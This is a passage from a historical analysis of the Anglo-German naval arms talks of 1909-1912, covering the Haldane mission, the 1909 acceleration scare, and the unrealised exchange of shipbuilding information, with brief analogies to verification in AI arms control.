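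Linking ships to neutrality made sense for Bethmann, since limits on the fleet were the one thing he could offer that Britain badly wanted. A government today might similarly offer to limit AI training in return for an end to export controls on chips. But because of the link, the failure to agree on neutrality also stopped progress on ships. The talks on Africa and the Baghdad railway did not depend on the naval question, and they continued. By Asquith's account, the two governments had practically settled a draft by early 1914. They had not signed it when war broke out, largely because Grey insisted on publishing it at once, along with a renewed treaty between Britain and Portugal, and the German foreign ministry objected.

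### What each side expected if the talks failed

A government that expects to do well without an agreement will demand large concessions in return for one. Some senior German naval officers expected Germany to do very well without one. In October 1911, three months before Cassel carried the British memorandum to Berlin, Vice Admiral Capelle, a colleague of Tirpitz, set out their reasoning in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet*.

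He argued that Britain had more to fear from an arms race than Germany did, because it had committed itself to laying down two ships for every German one and could not, for political reasons, keep its forces concentrated in the North Sea forever. If Britain ruled out war and could not keep up the race, it would have to seek an agreement. Germany should therefore, he concluded, give Britain "the cold shoulder" and wait while the shipyards completed the ships under the existing Navy Law. He predicted that in the next few years Britain would choose Germany over France and openly propose an alliance.

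On this reasoning, Germany had no reason to limit its fleet in February 1912 for little in return, because its terms would improve every year. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, writes that Wilhelm II took London's readiness to talk as confirmation that fear of his fleet had changed its position. After so many years of shipbuilding, it would have been hard to persuade him to accept only a British promise not to attack.

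But Capelle also wrote that Germany should not enlarge the fleet further. He wanted it to complete its existing programme, and thought the two countries might eventually reduce their building together. The Novelle went against that advice by adding ships just as Britain made its approach. Capelle had also written that history would judge German naval policy a fiasco if it led only to a partnership in which one partner took all the gains.

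Capelle was right that Britain wanted relief from the heavy burden of the naval race, but he overestimated how much it would give up to get it. Britain instead found the money, brought battleships home from the Mediterranean and stayed with France. By Haldane's reckoning, naval estimates rose by more than £20 million under Churchill and his predecessor, to £51 million.

British ministers expected to keep their naval lead whatever happened in Berlin. Bönker describes their interest in arms control as a wish to hold the competition at the lowest level that still left Britain clearly superior. An agreement would make that superiority cheaper, but they did not need one to have it. So both governments believed they could wait. They could not both be right, and by 1912 the figures favoured Britain, but the belief was enough for each to hold out for better terms.

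### Who could refuse

Bethmann wanted an agreement more than anyone else in Berlin, but he could not deliver naval concessions because Tirpitz had an effective veto over them. In a passage of his memoirs that Asquith quotes, Bethmann complained that the head of the navy had "arrogated to himself a political authority far beyond his functions". He attributed much of that power to the public, which almost always took the navy's side when the naval authorities and the civilian government disagreed.

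Bethmann also conceded in his memoirs that introducing the bill had been a mistake, but insisted that he could not have dropped it without a visible change in the general political situation. This helps to explain why he kept asking for so much. He needed a British promise large enough to overcome Tirpitz at home, and Grey would not go that far.

The same problem affected how Bethmann presented the talks to the emperor. Röhl reports that on 10 January 1912 Bethmann told Wilhelm an agreement would bring Germany "a great colonial empire", made up of Portuguese and Dutch colonies and the Belgian Congo, and "drive a wedge into the Triple Entente" of Britain, France and Russia. By 7 February the emperor was imagining himself as leader of a United States of Europe. Tirpitz thought the British approach was a trick to wreck his fleet, and the emperor had to mediate between him and Bethmann. Bethmann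 may have exaggerated the prize to win over a ruler who loved his navy, but the arguments that worked best in Berlin were also the most likely to alarm London.

Officials in London had already guessed at Germany's aims. On 8 February, the day Haldane reached Berlin, Sir Arthur Nicolson, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote to Sir Francis Bertie, the British ambassador in Paris. He said the idea at the back of the German mind was "to detach us from our friends". The letter appears in *Isolating the Isolator* (Wilson 1982). Nicolson had no access to Bethmann's conversation with the emperor four weeks earlier, but he described its purpose fairly accurately.

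His suspicion was an old one. Wilson finds that the Foreign Office judged every German move, and the four-year search for a formula, by the likely effect on relations with France and Russia. In April 1909, when that search began, the official Eyre Crowe wrote that Germany aimed to frustrate any combination of great powers it did not dominate. This way of thinking would have made it hard for officials to recognise a limited German request if Berlin had ever sent one.

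These officials could warn ministers but could not overrule them, and by 1912 Grey controlled his department. He and the Cabinet made the decisive refusals. On 14 February Harcourt and Lord Crewe, another minister, wanted to go on discussing colonies, but Asquith and Lloyd George would agree only if Germany reversed its naval plans. A month later Grey resisted Haldane and Harcourt over the word "neutrality". The British also disagreed among themselves, but the foreign secretary and the prime minister held the same view, whereas the German chancellor was negotiating over ships that another man controlled.

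### The historians' dispute

Two of the participants, Asquith and Bethmann, disagreed over why the talks failed. Asquith blamed an unacceptable formula and Germany's refusal to discuss the main provisions of its naval bill. Bethmann thought the ships were important but not decisive. He believed Britain would not accept that, after an understanding with Germany, France and Russia could no longer be certain of British support. Asquith replied that they had never been certain of it. That is true, but it does not answer Bethmann's point, because a promise of neutrality would have ended even their hope of support.

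In 1928, Sidney Fay came close to Asquith's explanation but divided the responsibility more evenly. He argued that Britain would not limit its freedom to help France and Germany would not make concessions on ships. In 1935, E. L. Woodward put more of the blame on Berlin. He thought that Haldane and Bethmann both sincerely wanted an agreement, but that Germany hoped to break up the Entente in return for naval concessions. He also faulted the Germans for mistaking Haldane's non-committal remarks for firm promises.

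In 1998 Niall Ferguson argued that Britain was the inflexible side because it was already winning at sea, and that Bethmann was entitled to ask for something in return for accepting British naval superiority. The memorandum that Cassel took to Berlin gives this argument some support, because it offered in return only an assurance that Germany thought it already had. But Ferguson's case is weaker on what Germany offered. Berlin never made a firm proposal to abandon the Novelle, so Grey did not have to decide whether to promise neutrality in exchange for a real halt in the naval race.

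Klaus Hildebrand and Wolfgang Mommsen both looked for the cause inside the German government. Hildebrand argued in 2008 that Bethmann and his foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, lost a decisive struggle to Tirpitz and the emperor, who mistakenly believed that Germany could beat Britain in a naval race. Mommsen, in 1993, thought the emperor was not up to his constitutional duties, but he also blamed Bethmann and Kiderlen for thinking that Britain might promise unconditional neutrality. Only small steps that built confidence could have prepared the way for an agreement.

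Hildebrand explains the failure on ships well, but a victory for Bethmann at home would not necessarily have produced a deal. Metternich had told Grey that the extra sentence on neutrality would bind Britain only if Germany met British wishes on the naval programme. Grey still preferred his own text. He may have doubted that Germany would ever meet those wishes, but his objection to the sentence applied whether it did or not. The colonial talks and Anglo-German cooperation to contain the Balkan crisis of 1912-13 lend some support to Mommsen's idea of small steps, but neither led to a formal limit on ships.

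Röhl thinks the two governments' aims were incompatible, because Britain wanted to preserve a balance of power on the Continent and Germany claimed leadership of the Continent. In 2012, Christopher Clark was similarly pessimistic about the mission's chances, but for different reasons. He stressed that Haldane had no power to commit his government and that influential people in London opposed the mission from the start.

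Much of this dispute depends on how much neutrality Bethmann wanted. The Oklahoma State University thesis *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* argues that he gave up his demand for an absolute pledge and accepted one that depended on who the aggressor was. On this view, Fay, Paul Kennedy, Fritz Fischer and others made Germany look less reasonable than it was. The revised draft supports the thesis because it contains this condition. But according to the Foreign Office's account in *Diplomacy of 1912*, Metternich's March instructions showed that Bethmann would recommend giving up the essence of the naval bill only in return for absolute neutrality.

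Both claims can be true, because Bethmann could accept conditional wording in a draft and still hold out for an unconditional promise before he gave up the bill. The thesis is less convincing when it says that Britain refused any firm assurance against joining a French war of revenge. Grey's final text promised that Britain would not join an unprovoked attack, which would have covered a war of revenge started by France. The historians who describe the German demand as absolute are wrong about the February revision but probably right about what Germany wanted in exchange for the ships.

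### Did politics have to come first?

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau held that a "political settlement must precede disarmament". *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* tests this claim on the Haldane mission, but applies it to arms control because Britain and Germany discussed limiting weapons, not abolishing them. The thesis finds that the case supports Morgenthau. Britain held to the two-power standard and Germany to its deterrent fleet, and no naval agreement was possible while each thought the other's policy illegitimate.

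The outcome fits Morgenthau's prediction, but the order of events is harder to reconcile with it. The two governments disagreed about which settlement should come first, and each wanted the concession it was seeking before it made its own. The emperor wanted a purely political agreement, followed by a German announcement on ships. Asquith and Lloyd George wanted the naval increase reversed before Britain went further even on colonies.

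The thesis's version of the claim is also nearly impossible to refute. It holds that a political understanding requires each country to accept the other's arms policy, which would mean that a political settlement already includes a settlement about arms and cannot come before it. A more modest version is easier to defend. When each government's fleet is part of its plan for dealing with the other, they will not agree on ships while they disagree about what the ships are for. The colonial talks suggest that they can still agree on other things.

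### How much was left for distrust of figures?

The dispute over neutrality did not involve figures that inspectors could check. Even with inspectors in every German shipyard, Grey could not have known who would be to blame for a future war, or safely promised Germany, France's neighbour, that Britain would stand aside.

Britain and Germany disagreed about the figures for the Novelle's crews, and Churchill was willing to let experts check them. But even if Britain had accepted every German number, it would still have faced three additional battleships and a third active squadron, and its first condition had been that Germany should not enlarge its naval programme. The disagreement over crews affected how bad the bill looked to British ministers, but not whether they could accept it.

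The political causes therefore explain nearly all of the collapse. Officials on both sides strongly distrusted each other's intentions in 1912. Nicolson suspected a plan to isolate Britain and Tirpitz suspected a plan to stop his fleet, both with some reason. Doubts about German building figures dated from the panic of 1909, and the 1912 talks broke down before either government had to rely on the other's reports of its shipbuilding.

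## Why declared building figures were not believed

British doubts about German building figures grew stronger in the autumn of 1908, when the Admiralty learned that Germany had promised contracts for two large warships about six months before its published programme allowed. British politicians used the word "acceleration" for ordering or starting ships ahead of schedule. The news was true, but the Admiralty inferred from it that Germany would also finish its ships early, and warned that Germany might have seventeen dreadnoughts, or even twenty-one, by the spring of 1912. The published programme implied thirteen by then, and Germany actually had ten.

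Seligmann's 2010 study of Admiralty papers, *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, traces how accurate reports led to a bad forecast. Seligmann found that the Admiralty had several sources for the early contracts and that its leaders believed them. Lloyd George dismissed the evidence at the time as "contractors' gossip". Historians once commonly assumed instead that the naval lobby had whipped up the alarm to reverse several years of lower spending, as Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) recall in *Surpassing the German Challenge*.

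### How the Admiralty judged German capacity

The Naval Intelligence Department, the Admiralty branch that studied foreign fleets, drew heavily on public sources, including the Navy Laws, Reichstag debates, press notices of launches and German technical journals. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy received only £500 a year for secret work. To check these sources, the department relied on the naval attaché in Berlin, an officer who toured the German coast and visited the shipyards that would admit him.

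The attachés' estimates rose as the German yards grew. In September 1905 Captain Reginald Allenby thought that the four best private yards could start five battleships at once and deliver ten within five years. HMS Dreadnought soon put that estimate out of date, because many existing slipways, the sloping berths on which yards build hulls, could not launch so large a ship. Allenby's successor, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the yards again in the summer of 1906 and concluded that at full capacity they could produce nine battleships, three battle cruisers, 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers in two years and nine months. Alternatively, six yards could each complete one 18,000-ton battleship in two years. Dumas based his estimate on the yards' buildings, machinery and management, and could not check it against completed ships because no German yard had yet finished a dreadnought.

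His figures caused little alarm at first, because a dreadnought's hull took less time to build than its heavy guns and the mountings that carried and turned them. Krupp, the arms manufacturer at Essen, made most of Germany's heavy guns, so the Admiralty watched its works closely. The works grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. Krupp often let foreign officers visit, possibly in the hope of export orders. In August 1907 Dumas saw two workshops being built there for German orders alone, each with 22,000 square metres of floor.

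In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, wrote that once Krupp's new plant was running, gun production would keep pace with hull construction and Germany could double its output, laying down eight or nine battleships a year and finishing each in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty report two months earlier had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each delivered two years after the order.

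Some people who supplied such information stood to profit from alarm. The best known was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which would benefit directly if Britain spent more on its navy. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was expanding enormously. Captain Henry Jackson, a senior Admiralty officer, noted that he would like confirmation "from an unprejudiced source". The Admiralty had known about the extensions since 1905, and when Mulliner wrote again in 1908, Slade remarked that Mulliner had only confirmed what the attaché was already reporting. The public gave the warning more weight than the Admiralty had. In June 1909 the Standard newspaper quoted a letter of the same date as Mulliner's, according to a cable in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Its writer claimed Krupp would be able to produce far more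 than the whole of British industry.

Sir Trevor Dawson, who travelled to Germany on the Admiralty's behalf, also had a commercial interest. He ran the artillery and shipbuilding side of Vickers, a large British arms company that would gain if Britain ordered more ships. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted him, and not Mulliner, because he had been a naval officer. His naval service is a reason to think him competent, but it did not remove his commercial interest. Dawson's reports deserve more weight where he described what he had seen himself or where the attaché confirmed them.

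Other informants had motives of their own. In December 1908 a representative of Erhardt, a German arms firm that competed with Krupp, told a British officer in Constantinople that Krupp had bought machinery far beyond the needs of the naval programme, so that Germany could prepare secretly and then start a whole fleet at once. An Argentine commission shopping for warships toured Essen and the German yards in 1909 and reported that about a hundred large naval guns were nearing completion and that Germany had the facilities to arm any further ships it wanted. Companies hoping for an Argentine order had good reason to make their capacity look impressive.

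Manufacturers used nickel in armour plate and heavy guns, so purchases of the metal offered a check that did not depend on opinions about shipyards. Dawson reported in June 1909 that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of the year, roughly as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a year. A large German producer had also stopped exporting nickel, which left another 700 tons for German buyers. The Admiralty concluded that Germany was making armaments on a large scale. But the purchases could not show how much of the nickel would go into battleships or when any ship would be ready.

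### The two early contracts

Dumas heard the first rumours of early building in his last week in Berlin, at the end of July 1908. By his own later account, he told Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, that Germany was slightly bringing forward the dates of two ships "almost wholly for business purposes", so that the yards would not have to lay off men during a slump. Fisher's letters support this account. On 14 August he wrote to Reginald McKenna, Churchill's predecessor as minister for the navy, that Germany might start an extra dreadnought because its dockyards were short of work. So the Admiralty had a harmless explanation for early building before it had firm evidence of the contracts.

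The evidence came in October, when a Berlin newspaper reported that Germany had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme, which should not have been ordered before 1 April 1909. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the report. In November he reported that builders were collecting materials, and in January he named the Schichau yard at Danzig as one of the builders. Schichau refused to let him in, which he took as a sign that it had something to hide.

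In late February 1909 Dawson visited the shipyards himself. At Hamburg, Blohm und Voss let him into the commercial section of its yard, from which he could see the naval slips. He found no extra warship under construction, but the plating shop seemed busier than the known orders required. At Danzig, Schichau turned him away, so he walked out on the ice in front of the yard. From there he saw that a small cruiser had already left its slip and that workmen had begun the keel of a large battleship in its place, more than a month before the yard was due to receive the contract.

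Published German budgets could not have shown whether the declared building figures were true, because they listed how many ships Germany had authorised but not how far each had progressed. Heath reported that the navy could carry unspent money into later years. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1910), a minister explained that the law also allowed money assigned to one ship to be spent on another.

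British contractors were getting early notice too. McKenna admitted in Hansard's *supply of gun mountings* that they had learned in November 1908 that orders were likely, although Parliament could not approve any until March. He insisted that this notice was not an order, a distinction Germany could also have drawn. Hansard (1909) records a similar answer from October 1909, when the Admiralty had already made provisional arrangements for the gun mountings of a ship whose keel it did not expect to lay until the following April. Both governments wanted their manufacturers to prepare before the legislature had voted the money.

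### Thirteen, seventeen or twenty-one

McKenna presented his estimates to the Commons on 16 March 1909. The Spectator (1909) summarised his difficulty as being that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building. A cable in Papers Past reports his forecast that Germany would have thirteen dreadnoughts in 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912.

These totals correspond to successive yearly programmes. The programmes up to 1908-9 came to nine ships, and the four of 1909-10 made thirteen. Another four in each of the next two years would bring the total to seventeen and then twenty-one. Sir Alfred Winsloe, an officer on the Admiralty board, counted in the same steps in a private letter of January 1909. He expected seventeen German dreadnoughts by April 1912, and thought twenty-one possible if Germany repeated its early ordering the following year. Seligmann puts the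 British total for that spring at eighteen. Grey counted sixteen British ships built, building or certain, and another four in doubt that would have made twenty. On any of these counts, seventeen German ships would have made the two-power standard meaningless.

The forecast depended on when Germany started a ship and how long it took to finish one. Slade wrote in October 1908 that if Germany started its ships six months before the financial year, it might complete them in little more than two years. German yards actually took 36 to 40 months. The table shows when a ship of the 1909 programme would have been ready under each assumption.

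| | Built in 24 months | Built in 36 months | Built in 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract on 1 April 1909 | April 1911 | April 1912 | August 1912 |
| Full start on 1 November 1908 | November 1910 | November 1911 | March 1912 |

The Admiralty's error lay mostly in how long it expected German ships to take to build, though it had spent months establishing when they were started. An early start could bring a ship forward by five months at most, while the Admiralty underestimated building time by twelve to sixteen months. If Germany had built ships in two years, it could have had seventeen by April 1912 without any early contracts, because four ordered on 1 April 1910 would have been ready by then. To reach twenty-one, it would have had to start another four by the same order date, a year ahead of the programme. At Germany's actual building speed, no ship ordered after April 1909 could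 have been ready in time, and even the four ships of the 1909 programme were doubtful.

Seligmann identifies two causes of delay that hardly appear in the surviving intelligence papers. The first was the supply of armour. A single combine, Krupp-Dillinger, made almost all the navy's plate and usually delivered it late, and Tirpitz's office could do little about this because it had nowhere else to buy. The second was the office's own procurement system. Officials changed designs in haste, builders had to correct avoidable errors, and inspectors came late or rejected important parts. Tirpitz had long wanted faster construction and was displeased that he could not get it.

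The Admiralty had seen excellent yards and an excellent gun factory and assumed they would produce ships quickly. It had allowed for one slow component, the mountings, and when Krupp appeared to have solved that problem, it did not ask what the next bottleneck would be. Estimates of a rival's AI computing capacity could go wrong in the same way if they were based on the number of chip factories and left out a slower input.

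The Admiralty's leaders evidently believed their figures. Asquith had appointed McKenna, a former financial secretary to the Treasury, largely to restrain naval spending, and McKenna risked his reputation for strict economy by asking for more ships. The junior Sea Lords, the other naval officers on the board, were ready to resign. In January 1913 an internal Admiralty handbook still stated that Germany had conditionally allotted the two contracts in autumn 1908. Even so, the Admiralty's leaders already feared Germany and their service would gain from a larger programme, which may have made the worst interpretation easy to accept. Seligmann considers this bias possible but thinks they were more probably being prudent.

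Lloyd George and Churchill thought four new ships would be enough, while the opposition campaigned for eight. The Cabinet settled on four at once and four more if needed. A correspondent of The Spectator (1909) complained that this was too indefinite, and that it had forced the Commons to debate questions the government should have decided on Admiralty advice.

In July McKenna confirmed that the second four ships would be built, to be ready by March 1912. The early contracts had done most to create the demand for eight ships, but by then they were no longer the only reason he gave for building them. In Hansard's *shipbuilding naval policy*, he also pointed out that Italy and Austria each had a new programme of four large ships, and that Germany had laid down eleven large ships in three years while Britain laid down eight.

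### What Germany declared

Germany had meanwhile told Britain what it intended. Grey raised the matter in early January 1909, when London already knew of the contracts, and the replies reached him over the following weeks. The most specific arrived only after the Commons had begun debating the estimates. According to Warshipsresearch's *england and german naval shipbuilding* (2011), a translation of a press report from the time, Asquith had a confidential statement on 10 March that Germany would not have thirteen dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. The British were unsure whether the figure included battle cruisers until a speech by Tirpitz in mid-March made clear that it did.

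Grey set out Germany's full declaration on 29 March, in the debate Hansard records as *vote of censure*. Germany would not accelerate its programme. It had promised contracts for two of the 1909-10 ships in advance, on condition that the Reichstag later granted the money. Those ships would be ready for trials no earlier than April 1912 and for service no earlier than October. Germany would not invite tenders for the other two until late summer.

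The same day, Tirpitz admitted the early contracts in the Reichstag. He had promised the battleship later named Oldenburg to Schichau and the battle cruiser later named Goeben to Blohm und Voss. He said he had done so to get a better price, that the yards knew they would not be paid until the Reichstag voted the money, and that his office expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909. He added that if Schichau had started early to keep its workmen, it had not done so on his instructions.

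His explanation agreed with what Dumas had told Fisher the previous August, and his dates proved correct, since neither ship entered service early. But the admission came nearly two weeks after Asquith had told the Commons about the early orders, and Seligmann notes that Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of the programme. He was asking London to believe him about completion dates just after it had found his denials about contract dates to be false. Two days before Asquith's speech, Fisher had written to a royal secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

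Asquith also overstated the case when he told the Commons that Germany had brought forward all four ships of the 1909 programme, since Tirpitz had promised only two. Grey conceded on 29 March that the Admiralty had assumed Germany might do for four ships what it had done for two, and that any error was an overestimate. The correction did little to calm the opposition, because the argument had by then shifted to what Germany was capable of building.

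In public, hardly anyone accused Germany of lying. Arthur Lee, who moved the censure motion for the opposition, said that he fully accepted the German government's stated intention and that Britain had no legitimate grievance against it. But he objected that governments and circumstances change, while a battleship takes at least two years to build, so Britain should plan against everything Germany had the capacity to build. Grey rejected the motion but accepted much of this reasoning. He said Germany could stockpile turrets and enlarge its plant without breaking its word, then build quickly if its intentions changed. Germany allowed six months for trials, so in an emergency it might use a ship that much earlier than the declared date. The declaration also did not cover 1913 or 1914, when ten more ships might appear.

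Grey also said that firm information that Germany was accelerating would be a reason to build faster, and that a lack of information might be one too, because the government would give "the benefit of the doubt on the side of national safety". This rule was defensible for an island that imported most of its food, but it meant that Germany could not reassure Britain just by stating its plans accurately. Its shipyards and Krupp's workshops would still have the capacity to build faster.

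Grey was less alarmed about capacity than Slade had been. He told the Commons that Britain could build considerably more hulls and engines than Germany and probably more heavy guns. Only gun mountings were in doubt, and the Admiralty had already arranged for British manufacturers to expand. Anxiety about German capacity led Britain to enlarge its own, and German observers could now question the purpose of that expansion.

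Public statements in Germany made the declaration harder to accept. Tirpitz told the Reichstag in March that Germany would have only thirteen dreadnoughts in autumn 1912 and that he did not know how McKenna had arrived at more. But the newspaper of the Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, called it a regrettable weakness to have told Britain anything, according to a cable in Papers Past. Another cable there reports that Count Reventlow, a German naval writer, denied that Germany had given any such assurance and boasted that its yards could build faster. Members of the Reichstag's budget committee wanted to know why Tirpitz's figures differed from McKenna's, but the chancellor and the foreign minister declined to attend.

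In July McKenna told the Commons that Germany had laid down one ship of the 1909 programme the previous year. He called this an admitted acceleration and said the only explanation was that Germany wanted the ship as early as possible. This was wrong, and the Admiralty had reason to know it, because Dumas had given Fisher another explanation eleven months earlier. At the beginning of August the Cologne Gazette conceded that a yard had laid down one of the ships before the financial year began, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *THE GERMAN NAVY*. Someone who knew only that the keel had been laid early and that Germany had been slow to admit it might well have agreed with McKenna.

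Yet Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909) records the Foreign Office saying on 3 August that it still believed Germany had made the declaration in good faith and had no information that German intentions had changed. Ministers saw no contradiction in both believing the declaration and ordering four more ships.

By March 1910 the Admiralty had official completion dates for six of the eight large ships in the 1908 and 1909 programmes. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910) gives 8 April 1912 for both Oldenburg and Goeben, three years and a week after the proper contract date. Asked whether his own sources confirmed the dates, McKenna replied that no information could confirm or contradict a statement about what would happen in 1911 or 1912. An inspector in the yard at Danzig could have reported how much of Oldenburg had been built, and perhaps that its armour was late, which would have improved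 the forecast a good deal. But he could not have proved that Germany would keep to its timetable for another two years.

Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote later that month that the important point was "what they can do when the need arises", not what the Germans said they had built or meant to build. The Admiralty had followed that principle for over a year, and had forecast seventeen ships as a result. The German declaration that there would be fewer than thirteen until the end of 1912 was more accurate.

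### What Berlin made of British figures

There is much less evidence that Germans disbelieved British building figures. Parliament publicly debated the number of ships each year, so Britain had less opportunity to order a battleship secretly. But declared programmes were still an unreliable guide to what Britain would build. McKenna pointed out that in each of the four years from 1903-4 to 1906-7, governments had announced a programme and then substantially reduced it. In 1909 Britain announced four ships and left four more undecided for several months.

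The best evidence comes from the reports of the German naval attachés in London, held in the military archive at Freiburg and studied in *The significance of the German navigation attashes' reports from London and Petersburg* (Sinegubov, Shilov and Kudryavtsev, 2025). Karl von Coerper, attaché until March 1907, was instructed to keep the German programme out of sight as far as possible, and he said little about it to his British colleagues. His superiors were pleased when his reports suggested that the British were underestimating the German fleet. The British therefore had some reason to suspect German secrecy well before the early contracts.

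Coerper's successor, Wilhelm Widenmann, tried to forecast British building much as Slade forecast German building. In September 1908 he expected Britain to start twelve battleships in 1909, six in 1910 and four a year from 1911 to 1917. In November he cut the 1909 figure to seven. Britain ordered eight, so his first estimate was 50 percent too high. He corrected it before the scare began, and his revised estimate was closer than the Admiralty's estimate of German building.

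Widenmann also obtained a British comparison of the two fleets and saw that it left out some German ships under construction. Tirpitz, the head of the German navy, told him to inform Metternich, the German ambassador, so that Britain could not later accuse Germany of hiding the ships.

Widenmann doubted British motives more than British numbers. He predicted that the Liberal government would use the German danger to justify a large programme that would also relieve unemployment, and that the opposition would support it. He thought American building was a further reason for the programme, because by his count German and American yards together had laid down six more dreadnoughts than Britain by the end of 1908. His explanation had some basis, since Britain's two-power standard covered more than the German navy. But it left out the intelligence that had persuaded McKenna, which made the scare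 seem more deliberate than it was.

Britain's eight ships divided the German leadership. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor until 1909, wanted to limit battleship building in exchange for a promise of British neutrality, and Metternich agreed with him. The emperor and Tirpitz blamed commercial rivalry for the hostility and insisted on completing the Navy Law. Tirpitz would consider an agreement only if it fixed a ratio of three German ships to four British, or two to three. The country's leaders met in early June 1909 but did not settle the disagreement.

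In the second half of 1909 Widenmann complained that the Admiralty was openly ignoring what Germany told it about the German fleet. He concluded that the British government had already chosen its policy and that no German figures would change it. His conclusion was too simple, because ministers did accept the German declaration as a statement of present intentions. But he was right that they would not base their own programme on it.

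Widenmann, the German naval attaché in London, was still suspicious in 1912. Sinegubov and colleagues report that he gave Haldane's visit a small chance of success and thought its real purpose was to break up the Navy Law and slow its execution. Tirpitz agreed, which was one reason he conceded so little to Haldane. Metternich had been trying to have Widenmann removed since the end of 1911 because they disagreed about the fleet and the value of a treaty with Britain. Berlin recalled Widenmann on 4 April 1912.

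## The exchange of information and the inspections that never took place

Grey believed that the two navies could prevent another scare like the one in 1909 by telling each other what they were building. He proposed this in the censure debate that March, and the two governments were still negotiating it three years later. Both accepted the idea in public but never put it into practice. When Tirpitz eventually told a British attaché that he could inspect the German yards, the Admiralty instructed the attaché not to.

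### Grey's proposal

*The Navy* (1909), the Taranaki Daily News' report of the debate, gives Grey's reasoning. Grey said the two countries might agree to limit or reduce naval spending, or compare their naval estimates each year in advance. If neither was possible, the two admiralties could exchange information on the progress of their ships, so that each could say it knew the other's programme. He knew of no other way to end scares completely.

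Berlin had already given London some answers that winter, but only orally and with nothing in return. Grey told the Commons that he had not asked for them and had merely let Germany know in January what Britain had heard. But Woodward writes in *The Question of German Acceleration, 1909* that the government put "definite and plain questions" to the German ambassador. Grey and Woodward may have been referring to different conversations. Grey wanted to make the exchange regular and mutual.

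He admitted that any arrangement would have to rest on British superiority at sea, and that German ministers might be accused at home of helping Britain keep it.

Other answers that day also revealed practical problems. Hansard records McKenna saying that the Admiralty commissioned HMS Dreadnought 17 months after first ordering materials for it, but had ordered the gun mountings about six months before the materials. The ship therefore took 17 or about 23 months to build, depending on the starting point. Any exchange of dates would have needed a rule on whether a ship began with its mountings, contract, materials or keel, and the two governments had just quarrelled over that point. British ministers could also hardly have declared their full programme to Germany, since, as Arthur Lee said for the opposition, they did not claim to know what they would decide in a few months about half of it.

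McKenna also refused to tell MPs more about the guns on German ships than Germany had published, because he considered such details secret. If the admiralties had treated exchanged figures the same way, ministers could have vouched for them in Parliament but not shown them to the newspapers and opposition members who had spread the alarm.

### Captain Watson

Woodward dates the proposal for an exchange of information to 1910 and 1911, after two rounds of talks in 1909 that he calls "negotiations at cross-purposes". Captain Hugh Watson, who succeeded Heath as naval attaché in Berlin in August 1910, took up the idea at once. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) describes him as urbane, sociable and eager to rebuild relations between the two navies. On 24 August Watson met Tirpitz, who was passing through Berlin, and handed him several notes. McKenna had authorised Watson to present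 some of them, and the director of naval intelligence had suggested that he could present others as the Admiralty's views if he had the opportunity.

Watson then suggested to all the senior officers and officials he met that an agreement on exchanging naval information was possible. The Foreign Office reprimanded him for interfering in a political matter, and the Admiralty disowned him.

This was hard on Watson, since the Admiralty's minister had approved part of what he took to Tirpitz. He was probably faulted for promising too much to too many people in a negotiation that the Foreign Office considered its own. Sinegubov and colleagues report that German naval attachés also exceeded their authority, which angered Bülow and Bethmann and contributed to the removal of Coerper and Widenmann. In both countries, naval officers had the information but diplomats and ministers controlled the talks.

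### Agreement in principle

In December 1910 Bethmann told the Reichstag that an open exchange of views would be the best way to remove distrust over the two countries' forces. In February 1911 Thomas McKinnon Wood, a junior Foreign Office minister, confirmed that informal discussions were continuing, according to Hansard (1911). By early April Bethmann had given another speech, in which he rejected any limit on armaments but accepted an exchange of information.

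William Peel, a member of Parliament, asked Grey on 6 April what purpose an exchange could serve if Germany would not limit anything. According to Hansard, Grey replied that he saw nothing in Bethmann's remarks on limits that made an exchange less practicable or desirable. He added that an exchange would also help to reduce spending if it removed distrust. The next day McKenna announced that the two governments had agreed in principle to an exchange, according to a cable in the Evening Post.

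Grey's argument depended on the truth being less alarming than what Britain guessed. This was true in 1909, when the Admiralty's forecast was far too high. But in February 1912, British ministers became more alarmed when they read the draft Novelle.

### What the two governments left unsettled

On 20 April, according to Hansard, Peel asked whether the exchange of information would take place before or after the government presented its yearly naval estimates. McKinnon Wood said he could give no details, and when Peel pressed him, he repeated that he could not answer.

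The usefulness of the information would have depended on when it was exchanged. An exchange before the estimates would have given each government time to adjust its plans to the other's, but British ministers would have been telling a foreign power what they had not yet told Parliament. After the estimates, figures for new ships would mostly have repeated what Parliament and the Navy Law had made public, so an exchange would have been useful only if it covered contracts, keel dates and progress in the yards.

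None of these answers mentioned visits to shipyards, so the parliamentary record does not show what an attaché would have been allowed to see. Until then attachés had depended on the goodwill of each yard, so a right to watch a hull being built would have been new.

The two governments did not settle the details over the following year either. The Moroccan crisis, which set Britain and Germany against each other within three months of McKenna's announcement, probably caused much of the delay in 1911. By January 1912 Britain had yet to answer a German proposal. According to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre, Churchill wrote to Grey on the 11th suggesting that the government reply after the German elections. Voting began the next day, so he may have meant a delay of only a few weeks. But by the end of the month ministers were pursuing a broader agreement. Cassel had gone to Berlin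 with his memorandum, and none of its three points asked for an exchange of figures.

On 1 April 1912, two weeks after Bethmann had rejected the British neutrality formula, an MP named King asked Churchill whether any information had been exchanged and whether it covered ships already under construction or only planned ones. A year had passed since the agreement in principle to exchange information, but Churchill would say only that negotiations with Germany were in progress (Hansard (1912)).

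The two governments never began an exchange of information. Watson had also lost hope. Seligmann writes that after the effort broke down, Watson grew suspicious of Tirpitz and of the group he called "the Large Navy Party".

### The invitation to Captain Henderson

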